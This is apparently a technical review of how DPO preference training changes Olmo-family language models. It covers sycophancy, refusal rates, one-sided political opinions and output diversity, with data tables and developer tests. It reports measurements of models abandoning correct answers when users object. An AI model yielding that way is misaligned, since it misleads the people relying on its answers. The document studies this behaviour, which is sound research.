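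Olmo 3 7B Instruct changed 12.5% of its correct answers when tested after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after reinforcement learning. Its MMLU accuracy rose slightly over the same stages, from 56.3% to 58.0%, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the increase in changed answers.

These rates exclude six messages in which the user names a specific wrong option. The model gave in to those messages 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO. The SFT model already accepted almost every wrong option the user named, and DPO made it more likely to give in when the user objected without naming one.

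DPO doesn't always have this effect. In Tülu 3 8B, whose preference pairs used answers from many models, rated by a GPT judge, the rate fell from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0% after DPO. Blank and colleagues then kept the Tülu prompts but took every chosen answer from Qwen3 32B and every rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. DPO on those pairs raised the rate to 27.0%.

The two kinds of pair in Olmo 3's own dataset also had different effects. Training only on the delta-learning pairs, which came from the same two Qwen models, gave a rate of 38.1%. Training only on the pairs ranked by GPT-4.1 gave a rate of 21.1%, an increase a little less than half as large as the one from the full dataset.

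Replacing the DPO loss with other losses that contrast good answers with bad ones didn't help. On the full dataset, six such losses, including IPO, SimPO and KTO, gave rates between 32.4% and 44.5%. SFT on the chosen answers alone gave 21.3%. The cause therefore appears to be the combination of these particular pairs with any contrastive loss.

### How neutral pairs could teach agreement

Blank and colleagues propose that the model learns the difference between the two writers. Suppose model $C$ writes every chosen answer and model $R$ every rejected one. Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, the implicit reward that best predicts the labels is then

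$$\hat r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}$$

This reward favours anything that $C$ is more likely to write than $R$, whether or not it improves the answer. Qwen3 32B changed 13.6% of its correct answers under pressure, while Qwen3 0.6B changed 0.6%. If the student learns this difference from ordinary answers, it may also show it in conversations unlike any in the training data. The student can also go well beyond both $C$ and $R$, as happened with the model trained to prefer three section headings to two.

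To test this, the team trained 15 more models on answers from different pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. The table shows some of the results, in percent. Olmo's sycophancy rate before DPO was 12.5%.

| Chosen over rejected | Chosen writer's rate | Rejected writer's rate | Olmo after DPO |
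|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 13.6 | 0.6 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B over 32B | 0.6 | 13.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 14B over 4B | 5.3 | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3 4B over 14B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 32B | 46.4 | 27.1 | 17.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 7B | 27.1 | 46.4 | 11.9 |

The OLMo 2 pairs fit the explanation well, because preferring the smaller but more sycophantic model raised the student's rate. The pairs from Qwen3 14B and 4B don't fit, because preferring the slightly less sycophantic 14B model doubled the student's rate and preferring the 4B model halved it. Some other difference between large and small models probably matters too. It may be instruction following, since several of the messages tell the model to correct itself, and a model that has learned to follow instructions better may also comply with that one.

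Reversing the labels, so that Qwen3 0.6B's responses were preferred to Qwen3 32B's, almost eliminated sycophancy on these messages. It isn't a practical remedy, though, because it also cut MMLU accuracy to 39.3%, in part because the model often failed to give a readable answer.

The preference pairs themselves don't appear to encourage sycophancy. Only 4% contain more than one turn, and a search found 11 in which the user corrected a fact, all with two answers that complied with the user. A language-model judge found agreement with the user's view in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one answer endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time, so training on these pairs would discourage sycophancy on this point.

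Attempts to find the responsible pairs failed. One method ranks pairs by how closely the difference in activations between the chosen and rejected answers matches the change in the model's activations after DPO. Removing the 60,000 highest-ranked pairs didn't lower the rate, although in earlier work removing 30,000 pairs with this method had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%. Another method selects pairs whose chosen answers become relatively more likely when a system prompt tells the model to yield to social pressure. With Olmo's training settings, 25,000 of these pairs had no more effect than 25,000 random ones.

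The amount of data mattered more. Random samples of 10,000, 50,000 and 75,000 delta-learning pairs gave rates of 14.3%, 27.3% and 31.1%. A developer could therefore discard more than 70% of the full dataset and still get the whole increase. These results are consistent with a weak signal spread over most of the pairs, but they don't show what the signal consists of.

Blank and colleagues suggest choosing writers with similar sycophancy rates, or drawing on many models and using a judge. Both suggestions seem reasonable for student models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but the study covers no other sizes and only one kind of factual question.

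### Agreement that predates DPO

A model might also change its answer simply because it is asked twice. To control for this, Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave models short moral stories, wrote the first verdict themselves, and measured how much more often the models abandoned it after a contrary opinion than after a neutral remark.

Tests of 741 checkpoints from 30 model series found that most series yielded to users before any post-training. In Olmo 3 7B, the effect of a contrary opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps of a late pretraining phase, when the developers added instruction data. Later, Instruct training lowered the effect and Think training raised it, each by about 15 points or less.

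The fall in yielding in the Instruct model doesn't contradict Blank and colleagues' result. Huang and Cai compare the final model with the base model on moral judgements, while Blank and colleagues compare the DPO model with the SFT model on facts. Yielding could fall during SFT and then rise partway back during DPO.

DPO also affects which questions a model yields on under pressure. Huang and Cai used each checkpoint to predict how strongly the final model would yield on each story. A score of 0 means the checkpoint's response to pressure adds nothing to what its unpressured answers predict, and 1 means a perfect prediction. For Olmo 3 7B Instruct, the score rose from 0.53 at the SFT checkpoint to 0.92 at the DPO checkpoint. For the Think model it rose only from 0.89 to 0.91, so SFT had already established most of the pattern.

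A before-and-after test should therefore record results for each question as well as the average. It should include objections with and without a proposed answer, and a neutral second message for comparison.

### Fewer refusals

In a short ICLR 2026 paper, *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels measured the values that Olmo 3 7B Instruct expressed at each stage of training. Safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. Most of the change during DPO came from the model refusing less often. A model that refuses fewer questions expresses views on more of them, which can look like a change of values.

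The researchers could predict much of the change without training the model. They represented each value as a direction $v$ in the model's internal activations, then calculated how far the chosen answers differed from the rejected ones along it:

$$(a_c - a_r) \cdot v$$

Here $a_c$ and $a_r$ are the activations for the two answers. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes, although Sun and colleagues think the method was probably just detecting the lower tendency to refuse. This correlation is compatible with the failed searches for sycophantic pairs, because a small difference added up over a whole dataset can predict a change even if no small group of pairs is responsible for it.

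Two pieces of evidence suggest that the preference pairs drive the fall in refusals: a prediction made from the dataset alone, and the drop in safety after training on Chatbot Arena votes. The DPO loss can also contribute. When Razin and colleagues trained models to refuse more, likelihood displacement made them refuse less.

Fewer refusals can be good or bad, depending on the request. A developer should test the model before and after DPO on harmful requests and on harmless ones that resemble them, and report a separate refusal rate for each type. Checking refusals before giving the model a values questionnaire also makes the answers easier to interpret.

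### One-sided opinions

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when training data favour one group's opinions. They took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers, and varied each group's share of the training data in steps of 10%. They trained three base models with SFT, alone or followed by DPO, GRPO or both.

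On questions that the training data covered, every sequence produced models more one-sided than the data, so this exaggeration is not specific to DPO. Sequences that ended in GRPO exaggerated the imbalance less than SFT alone or sequences that ended in DPO did.

DPO was worse than SFT at removing a preference the model already had. A second round of SFT on balanced data brought models back to roughly equal agreement with both groups, but DPO on balanced data changed them little. For the most one-sided models, removing the preference with DPO took data with a clear majority of opposing opinions.

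The DPO loss explains why. Suppose a share $q$ of the pairs on a question prefer answer A to answer B, and the rest prefer B. The loss is lowest when

$$\log \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} + \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{q}{1-q}$$

With balanced data the last term is zero, so the model keeps the reference model's preference exactly. With beta at 0.1, a 60% majority for A in the data would move a model that began evenly split to 98% for A. If the model began at 99.99% for A, B would have to be preferred in just over 70% of the pairs to bring it to an even split.

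Old preferences persist because of the loss and its frozen reference, so balancing the pairs won't fix the problem. A developer can check for it by asking the model the same survey questions before and after DPO and comparing its answers with those of several groups. Liu and colleagues found less exaggeration when models reasoned before answering, so the test should have the model reason first only if it will do so in actual use.

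### Less varied answers

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured variety with the branching factor, which estimates how many next tokens remain plausible at each step of an answer. For answers $Y$ of $N$ tokens to a prompt $x$, it is

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N} H(Y \mid x)\right)$$

where $H$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's distribution over whole answers. A model that always chooses evenly between two tokens has a branching factor of 2. If it chooses one of them 80% of the time, the factor is 1.65. Yang and colleagues first discard the least likely tokens at each step, keeping those that together hold 90% of the probability.

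On a story-writing task, the branching factor of OLMo 2 7B fell by 42.3% during SFT and 20.5% during DPO. In the 13B model, it fell more during DPO (25.6%) than during SFT (14.9%).

PPO reduced variety as much as DPO did in a separate set of public checkpoints. SFT reduced the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO and PPO each then reduced it to 2.17. This suggests that preference training in general narrows the output, though this is only one comparison. Iterative DPO kept more variety, which Yang and colleagues attribute to training on the model's updated answers. But PPO also trains on fresh answers, so that can't be the whole explanation.

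The branching factor usually falls as an answer goes on, so DPO could lower its average just by making answers longer. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, mostly avoided this problem by cutting all the answers to a prompt to the same length. A separate model read ten answers to each prompt, and the score depended on how surprising the tenth was given the first nine, with a penalty for incoherent text. On AlpacaEval prompts, OLMo 2 7B scored 0.481 before post-training, 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning.

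The paper describes the fall from SFT to DPO as significant, but its table gives a p-value of 1.0. That p-value is probably an error, because the effect size in the same table would be highly significant with 150 prompts. A second set of prompts showed a similar fall, with a p-value of about 0.000003.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared the meanings of 16 answers that Olmo 3 7B gave to each prompt. The table shows the change in variety at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

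| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

Karouzos and colleagues argue that DPO had little effect on the Think model because SFT had left little variety to remove. That explains only part of the difference, because DPO removed about 37% of the remaining variety in the Instruct model but only 11% in the Think model. The two DPO datasets also differ, so the preference pairs may account for some of the gap.

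Some of the lost variety was among incorrect answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the overall loss in variety remained on HumanEval, but 57–64% remained in mathematics and 83% on IFEval. Less varied output also reduces the benefit of sampling repeatedly. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K score by 24 points, but the final Think model's by only 0.4.

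Counting different words can miss a loss of variety. In creative writing, the final Think model used a more varied vocabulary than the base model, but its stories were much more similar to each other in meaning. A useful test is to sample at least ten answers per prompt before and after DPO, at the same temperature, and compare how much answers of similar length differ in meaning. Where a program can check the answers, the developer should repeat the comparison with only the correct ones.
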